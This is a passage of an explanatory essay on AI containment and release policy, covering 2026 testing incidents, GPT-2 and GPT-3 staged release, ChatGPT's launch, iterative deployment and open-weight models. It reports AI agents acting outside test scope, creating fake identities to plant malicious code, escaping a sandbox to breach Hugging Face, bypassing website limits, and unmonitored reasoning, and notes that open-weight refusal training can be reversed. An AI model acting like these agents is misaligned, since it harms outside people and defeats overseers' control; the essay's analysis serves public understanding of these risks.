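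The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice for hacking tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Digital Trends reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs across models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities online to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI has since ended the practice of leaving internet access on.

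Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and obtained data that should have required a fee or a token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases Anthropic described in detail arose in everyday work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

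IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The Korean summary adds that this will last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. So a frontier developer took its own tests offline nearly five years after WebGPT, once connected tests had gone wrong, while its customers' agents stayed online.

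### Bad construction or a lost cause

One reading of these events is that isolation works and the developers did it badly. In the tests built by Anthropic's partner, the fault was a wrong setting. AISI's tests and many of the cases in the October report had no isolation. OpenAI did have a real barrier, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and didn't act on others. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get.

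Snehal Antani of the security company Horizon3.ai says in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team had similar breakouts in 2019, and he accuses the labs of fear-mongering. He and Evan Peña, who co-founded another security company, recommend treating an agent like an employee who might turn on the firm, giving it few permissions and recording everything it does. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach something it shouldn't, but it did find that models had used various faulty settings.

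The other reading is that no barrier will hold for long against models that keep improving. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" its sandbox, and that the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. The repair in early July also held for less than a day, although the people who made it didn't yet understand what they were dealing with. No independent party has confirmed how good the sandbox was. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title as the METR report, explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

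For the models of 2026, poorly built sandboxes explain more of the failures. Most involved a connection left open, and in the worst one OpenAI had tools that could probably have stopped the attack early. But whether a sandbox is good enough depends on the model inside it. One that safely held last year's model may have holes that only this year's model can find, and developers learn about those holes when a model gets out through them. Anthropic's clean result covers only tests that ran in its own tooling, and Anthropic relied on automated monitors to search them.

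This evidence doesn't settle the early explainers' claim, which was about superintelligence, but it does count against their picture of how an escape would happen. In the published accounts of these incidents, no agent had to persuade a reluctant gatekeeper, as Yudkowsky did in his games. A group of agents got out while trying to pass a test, and nobody stopped them for more than a week.

The dilemma about usefulness also arose in the tests. AISI left internet access on while testing models for dangerous abilities, even though the developers had weakened or removed the usual safeguards so that such tests would reveal what the models could do. Testing offline would have been safer, but it couldn't have shown what Mythos 5 does with an internet connection. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented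 some of its own cases. It also points out that real users give vague instructions every day.

### Did explainers talk developers out of it?

After OpenAI released plugins in 2023, a LessWrong commenter blamed safety writers for the lack of isolation. In a mock history, the commenter has Yudkowsky warn that AI will kill everyone, optimists suggest keeping it in a box, and Yudkowsky persuade them that a box won't work. Twenty years later, the optimists don't bother with a box because they agree it won't work, and the safety people are shocked. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been right about the box, but wondered whether OpenAI might have hesitated to put its models online if safety writers had pushed hard for isolation anyway. Plugins and Microsoft's Bing chatbot might then have arrived a year or two later, though the commenter admitted that nobody could know.

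Another participant supported the complaint with a story. The year before, this person had suggested training an AI on data that mentioned neither humans nor computers, running it in a sandbox, checking the games and art it produced, and then selling them. The plan is in the spirit of Chalmers, with a business model rather like that of the Omegas' films. People worried about AI safety replied that it might gain a little time but wouldn't work on the most superhuman systems. A few months later, after seeing what companies were actually doing, the same people found the plan quite reasonable.

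A commenter who plays chess made the best case for an imperfect sandbox. The program Stockfish would beat this person a hundred times in a row even without its queen, but it usually loses if it gives up its rooks as well. An imperfect sandbox might handicap an AI in the same way. Even if the AI could eventually escape, the sandbox would be useful if it made the first attempts clumsy enough for people to notice. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this. Its agents left traces for weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and a company that used the sandbox to detect escape attempts as well as prevent them could have acted on those traces.

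The charge is too sweeping an account of what safety writers believed. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant answered a similar complaint by saying that most of them agreed a box couldn't hold an improving AI for long, but had never agreed that boxing was useless in the meantime. The participant thought it reasonable to keep AIs off the internet, and said others had argued for that in the WebGPT thread. In 2010, Chalmers had recommended isolating early systems. Bloom and Multicore also accept that isolation may add some safety, and cite two papers on how to do it.

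Still, a paper or a forum comment puts very little pressure on a company. The explainers reached far more people, and they mostly taught newcomers why the box would fail. The complaint is fair on this point, because a reader could finish any of the explainers without learning that a temporary box might be worth having.

Yudkowsky's influence is much weaker as an explanation of why developers connected their systems to the internet. OpenAI connected WebGPT because doing so improved its answers, which was reason enough on its own. One commenter called the neglect of boxing the safety community's largest failure, but still expected OpenAI and its rivals to resist boxing because they wanted the most capable systems they could get.

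The events of 2026 suggest a narrower version of the charge that may well be true. By late October, OpenAI was building stricter sandboxes, AISI had stopped leaving internet access on by default, and Anthropic had taken its internal evaluations offline. All three acted within months of having a concrete reason, and none had to withdraw a product from customers. Someone who asked in 2021 for offline tests with working alarms would have been asking for something developers later proved willing to do.

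## Restricting who can use a model

Limiting who may use a finished model loses a developer customers, so this precaution should be harder to keep up than offline testing, which only makes tests somewhat less realistic. Yet frontier developers largely kept it up for almost four years. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model that looks almost harmless today, then put its successor behind a waiting list for 17 months. In 2022 Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot that the general public could not use. Explainers from those years that assumed cautious developers therefore described the leading companies fairly well.

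### GPT-2, one size at a time

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI was trying to stop people from misusing a fairly weak model, whereas the early explainers had wanted to keep a dangerous machine away from people.

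GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision to restrict the model an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build the same model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

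According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. The skeptics had some grounds for suspicion. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model while keeping it from everyone else.

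In May OpenAI replaced the plain refusal with a *staged release*, which means publishing a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, with checks between steps. It released a version with 345 million parameters and gave the two larger ones only to partners working on AI and security. Before each step it considered how easily people could get coherent text from the model, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. OpenAI, which did not yet have a product to sell, judged the 345-million version acceptable partly because many others could already train one.

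A version about half the size of the full model followed in August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between releases allow time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grow. The partners used that time to test how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers had found its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped pick the GPT-2 samples.

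OpenAI released the full model on November 5, along with several findings, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but warned that this was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

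An accuracy of 95% is too low. Suppose machines write 1% of a million posts, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by people.

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the precaution worked or that the danger was small, and the episode doesn't show which. The full model was now available to download, so nobody could reverse the release.

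### A waiting list for GPT-3

OpenAI never published the parameters of GPT-3. In June 2020 it offered the model through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get a reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the model was too large for most people to run, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. It called the API "inherently safer" than publishing a model, because nobody could adjust access to a published model later.

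The first customers joined a private test and needed OpenAI's approval before releasing an application to the public. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how the customer would handle misuse and how open-ended it was. They considered an application riskier if it let people generate large amounts of text on anything they liked, and safer if it kept to one topic, limited the length of replies or had a person check them. By September 2020, tens of thousands had applied for access. That month, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

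This was much like the restricted access that early explainers imagined, in which the developer chose the users and kept the model on its own machines. Keeping GPT-3 there made sense for both safety and profit, since a company that sells access has a strong reason to guard its model. The two goals conflicted over how many people should use it, because each new customer brings in revenue but also has to be monitored.

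On November 18, 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it served (OpenAI, 2021). It said better safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions more closely, a free filter for harmful content and monitoring for misuse. The company still barred customers from using the model for purposes such as political campaigning, spam and malware.

The image generator DALL·E 2 went through the same stages faster. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring, then added 1,000 new users a week, then ran a paid test with more than a million people, and opened sign-up in September.

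| System | First outside users | Full release or open sign-up | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 (smallest version) | November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 months |
| DALL·E 2 | Spring 2022 | September 2022 | About half a year |
| ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | The same day | None |

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on November 30, 2022, with a blog post and one tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's president tweeted that the chatbot had reached a million users within five days.

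Accounts of what the company expected came later, from people who already knew the outcome. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's team called the product a "low-key research preview" and worried that it would flop. Liam Fedus, who led part of the model's training, remembered that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The same account reports that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice that it had launched.

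The board didn't know either, according to two people who sat on it and testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Helen Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter and said she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

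Neither witness was neutral. Toner was on the board that briefly fired Altman in 2023, while Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Toner and Zilis agreed on this point despite their different loyalties, so it is probably true.

According to a summary of an article in Business Insider, rumours about Anthropic's chatbot pushed OpenAI to hurriedly add a chat window to its GPT-3.5 model and release it. If so, Anthropic's chatbot put pressure on a rival even while Anthropic was holding it back. The evidence is thin, though, and it fits a little awkwardly with OpenAI's low expectations for its own chatbot, since a company usually has less reason to rush out something it thinks is minor.

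The early explainers described two ways restraint could fail. Urban's engineers knowingly break a rule because competitors are close, and Alexander's twenty-first team is more careless than the other twenty. The release of ChatGPT fits neither very well. OpenAI had done more than most to establish restricted access, and by late 2022 any developer in a supported country could already sign up for GPT-3. If the recollections are accurate, its staff thought they were adding a convenient interface to a familiar kind of model. They seem not to have faced a clear choice between caution and profit, and the people whose job was to ask about caution were mostly not involved.

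Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Google, which had kept its own chatbot from the public the year before, responded with Bard. Anthropic also released Claude that year. Users soon published conversations in which Bing's chatbot lied to or threatened them. Some readers took these as a warning, and others thought the users had provoked the chatbot on purpose. Either way, the public was finding faults that closed testing might have revealed before release.

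OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had stopped choosing their users, but they still ran these chatbots on machines they controlled, so they could change a model, block a user or switch the service off.

### Testing before release

If millions of people get a model on its first day, the developer has to learn whatever it wants to from a small group before release. Press accounts in 2024 and 2025 described developers shortening their safety tests and releasing models before the safety reports meant to accompany them. A shorter test isn't always worse, because automated tests can do in days what once took people weeks. A late report is harder to excuse, because outsiders can't check the developer's reasoning until the public is already using the model.

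Several people who left OpenAI thought that safety work was losing out more generally. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team responsible for the long-term risks of very powerful AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan reports that about six people familiar with the team told Fortune it never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, said that nearly half the staff who once worked on long-term risks had left. OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment. These complaints come from people unhappy enough to quit or talk to reporters, but there were many of them and they agreed with one another.

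Toner testified that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, and there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. She thought the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So formal checks may have improved from a low starting point even while staff had less time to carry them out.

The latest complaint comes from emails described in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), in which employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that their worry was justified, because OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring software for those tests.

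OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had gone through the usual tests, but when a limited number of employees used it, it behaved in unwanted ways that the tests had missed, including getting around the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then let employees back in. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

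### The case for releasing early

That conclusion is the core of *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models to the public early in order to learn from their use. The company's fullest defence of the policy is *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers can prepare for a leap only by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI says this is why it treated GPT-2 that way. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, the best way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Early release also gives society time to adapt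 and brings people the benefits sooner.

GPT-3 is good evidence for this, because OpenAI thought carefully about misuse for two years and still apparently aimed its defences at the wrong threats. It had prepared for political disinformation, and limited the length of replies because earlier propagandists had written long articles. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, often for things it hadn't expected or hadn't thought would be common, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. The length limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

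The number of users also matters, because a rare fault may not appear until many people have used the model. Suppose a chatbot does something alarming in one conversation out of 100,000. If 200 testers have 50 conversations each, or 10,000 in total, there is about a 10% chance that any of them sees the fault. If a million people have one conversation each, about ten of them will see it, and the developer will almost certainly hear about it.

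In the same example, a middle stage with 10,000 users and 30 conversations each has about a 95% chance of revealing the fault at least once. A developer can therefore learn a great deal without releasing a model to everyone, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2 and again with its long-running model in 2026. The example supports limited release with monitoring better than it supports launching to the whole public at once. Even ten cases are too many if nobody can repair the fault afterwards.

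OpenAI accepts part of this. It writes that the risks of some future model may become unacceptable even given the benefits. It might then limit the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release things the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Tegmark's Omega Team took the last approach, selling films made by Prometheus while keeping Prometheus itself confined. Under iterative deployment, OpenAI therefore saves restricted access for a more dangerous model, and much depends on whether the company recognises that model when it arrives.

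### Did OpenAI misremember GPT-2?

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped plan GPT-2's release, objected to the company's account of it. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of that caution had rested on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He worried that OpenAI's account would encourage people to treat concerns as alarmist until somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Under that standard, he warned, a company will "just keep shipping", a mentality he called very dangerous for advanced AI.

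The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its announcement, OpenAI discussed fake news, impersonation and spam, and didn't mention a leap to AGI as a reason for holding the model back. But he also simplifies the story a little. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it adopted the staged release in May as a revision to that plan.

OpenAI's passage on GPT-2 exists in two wordings. In the one Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI says it treated GPT-2 with "disproportionate" caution and didn't release it. In the other, OpenAI calls the caution "outsized", adds that safety lessons come from such caution, and says it "initially" didn't release the model. The second wording describes what happened more accurately. In both, OpenAI still attributes the decision to an outdated theory, which is the part Brundage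 disputed.

Other critics objected to the policy itself. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. This seems to be the main weakness in OpenAI's argument, because lessons from one model help with the next only if the two fail in similar ways. The long-running model of 2026 failed in ways that tests for earlier models didn't cover. OpenAI still found those failures, but it did so by restricting access. Nolan also pointed out that the company hadn't mentioned staged release in its 2025 post.

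Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before developers have fixed it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the company should sandbox its models properly and make sure they were safe before releasing them. Neither says how a sandbox would have revealed the fraudulent medical adverts. Still, most users of a public chatbot haven't agreed to serve as testers, and neither have the people who receive spam written with it.

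### Drawing in rivals

Releasing a model early may also speed up other developers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". According to California Insider (2026), Zilis testified that people at OpenAI had often discussed how to avoid starting an arms race. She said that anyone who thinks AGI is more likely to be bad than good should want it as late as possible.

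A successful launch shows rivals that the product works and that people want it. They move money and staff towards it and release their own, and every developer then has less time to be careful with the next model. Iterative deployment improves safety only if the lessons are worth more than the time lost. Suppose that ChatGPT brought all later systems forward by a year. That would be a serious loss if researchers turned out to need one more year. Nobody has measured the value of the lessons or the amount of time lost.

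The usual reply is that somebody else would have released a chatbot anyway, since Google and Anthropic already had theirs and people wanted one. Waiting might even have made things worse. Developers would have had more computing power and better methods by a later launch, so the public might have encountered a much stronger system with less time to get used to it. ChatGPT also led many people who had ignored AI risk when it was a thought experiment to take it seriously.

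GPT-2 offers a partial test of the reply, because OpenAI did wait that time. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups who had reproduced the model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also reproduced it that month. So the reply was right that others could build the model, but in August OpenAI still knew of no public release of one the size of the full GPT-2. Teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had openly adopted staged release too. By November others had released larger models. Restraint by OpenAI and those who followed its example had delayed public release by roughly six to nine months.

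That was among researchers with little money at stake. A chatbot with millions of eager customers would probably have stayed private for less time, but Google and Anthropic were in fact waiting in November 2022. "Someone would have done it" is likely true of ChatGPT, but it might have happened a month later or two years later. Every developer can also use this argument at once, including those that are waiting only because the others are.

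## Releasing model weights to everyone

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. GPT-2 became one in November 2019. A company that runs a chatbot only on its own machines can switch it off at any time, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, because others can then run their own copies. The weights are ordinary computer files. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts those of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a consumer hard drive.

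A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all three precautions. It can't isolate the model, because each user decides what to connect it to. It can't choose the users, and it can't withdraw the model, because people keep their copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when its weights are published, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

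A developer can still test a model in isolation before publishing it and try to leave out dangerous abilities. Cost also limits who can run the biggest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 AI chips, so most people will use K3 through a hosting company, which can set its own rules. A government or a well-funded criminal group can run the model itself and avoid those rules.

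### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

People were arguing about whether to release powerful AI to everyone before any AI was very dangerous to release. When OpenAI started in December 2015, its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that everyone would be able to use it, not just a company like Google. Levy asked whether this would also help Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones. He argued that many AIs would likewise restrain an occasional villain, but that nothing could counteract a single, far more powerful AI if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it.

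Scott Alexander quoted and replied to the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex. He thought Levy and the founders were all wrong to assume that somebody could use a superintelligence like a microwave. Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil had the first superintelligence under control, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy", because that is more control than anyone has a right to expect.

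Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world can decide when the AI is first used.

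Alexander granted that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it, since sharing then stops any one group from gaining too much power. But he didn't think the danger of such a group was bad enough to justify the risk of sharing. He noted that Microsoft had dominated personal computing without taking over the internet, and that governments can break up monopolies. An AI that overpowered a government before the government could react would have to improve so fast that sharing wouldn't help. He also thought that even a world run by Google would be far better than extinction.

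Much of this depends on a sudden leap, such as Alexander's example of an AI going from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human in a month. Since 2015, models have improved over years, with many roughly equal at any one time, so the founders' picture of the near future has held up better than his. His point about the most careless user doesn't need a leap, though. It also undermines a comforting detail in his *Superintelligence FAQ*, written the following year. In the FAQ, twenty responsible teams lock their machines away and a twenty-first has to build its own, but if one of the twenty publishes its weights, the twenty-first can download them instead.

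Other explainers of the time mostly left out the possibility that developers would release model weights to everyone. The startup in Urban's story planned to sell its machine, and the Omegas in Tegmark's story kept theirs secret. OpenAI soon began sharing much less of its work.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta tried a compromise, giving the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. It said it wanted to help people without huge computers study such models. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. Restricting access to a file is much harder than restricting access to a service, because any recipient can share the file. If 1,000 people have a copy, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This leak did little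 obvious harm. Meta had promoted the models by saying that one of the smaller ones beat GPT-3, then almost three years old, on most tests.

In July 2023 Meta deliberately released Llama 2 and allowed nearly all companies to use it in products. Meta argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can find and fix its faults. It had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, but it also released the underlying models without that training. Meta admitted that Llama 2 was still far behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

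The gap then shrank. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching an open model's score and the publication of the open model's weights. By this measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, was 130. R1 was the first really capable open model that reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek let anyone use, change or sell it. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described giving models away as more cultural than commercial, and as a way to attract talented people.

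R1 probably made open models look closer to closed ones than they were. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. R1 did not match OpenAI's first reasoning models on these tasks, and no open model had done so eleven months after those models appeared. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in security as well as performance.

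In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It said it wanted people to run and adapt a capable model on their own machines and to build on American technology. Because the release could not be undone, OpenAI filtered some material about weapons out of the training data. Then, as an attacker might, it trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It judged that even these copies were below its threshold for high risk. On a general index from the research group Epoch AI, the larger model scores 140.8, about level with the 141.6 of o3-mini, a small closed model OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss, scores 150.

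Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights later that month. The company concedes in its announcement that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka puts the lag at 95 days. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and tells users to set explicit limits if they need them. It describes no safeguards against misuse and gives no reason for making the model open.

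Moonshot may have had commercial reasons to release K3's weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that three days after the launch Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power. If other companies host K3, more people can use it than Moonshot could serve alone. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), Moonshot's chief executive had said in March that open models were becoming a standard on which hardware makers have to prove their chips.

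*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by government testers, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into software) or from attacking a simulated company.

Moonshot was more careful with the next version. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that it did this by cutting hacking data. This suits an open model better than teaching it to refuse, because users can't unlock a skill the model lacks. They could try to train the skill back in, but that should take more work than removing a refusal.

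### Three months or eight

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grew by 29 days because no better open model came out in that time, and it keeps growing until one does.

Other measurements put the gap at three to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the longest estimate, eight months, for a single model. For hacking, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a gap of six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*, which is longer than Raschka's general figure.

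| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Digital Watch | Tested April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, two open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking, best open model | 6 to 7 months |

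AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so that gap has probably narrowed. The general gap shows no clear trend. All these figures count from a closed model's public release, but companies often have stronger unreleased models, and open models are further behind those.

A three-month lag is also more worrying when the model ahead can hack into a company than when it can't. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

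### What people do with open models

AISI warns that open weights can carry risks, but it also uses them in some of its own research. Some safety research requires looking inside a model, and outsiders can only do that if they have the weights. Open weights also let users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to an unusual job, and rely on it not to change, because no supplier can alter or discontinue their copy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of needs that a large company would have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a phone that has no signal. These models are small, and nobody has proposed confining them.

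The founders' old argument about concentrated power is stronger now that a few companies decide who may use the most powerful systems. An open model limits how much those companies can hurt a customer by raising prices or cutting off access. But users still have to pay for the chips to run it, 64 in the case of K3, so an open model does less to limit somebody with vastly more computing power, who can run a million copies of the same model while everybody else runs a few.

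*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that in July 2026, 25 companies sent a letter urging Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. They included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models. Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined the letter and Anthropic declined. Feng's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban and decided against it.

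The best recent example in favour of openness comes from cyber defence. Hugging Face wanted an AI to help analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models were no use, because both companies block much work on hacking, and a request to study an attack looks a lot like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

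Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, replies there that this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. Both views may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using an open model during a crisis, but most hospitals depend on someone else to fix their software.

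### Is holding back futile?

The security expert Bruce Schneier draws a much broader conclusion from the same episode in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). Since April, when Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, American companies had been trying to keep such abilities from ordinary users. Schneier thinks this can't work because K3 rivals the American models and nobody can put guardrails on it. Weaker models can also catch up, he says, if they run in a better *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. He therefore puts any American lead at a few months at most. He calls limits on users, export controls, kill switches and pauses all "futile", and wants defenders to have the best models.

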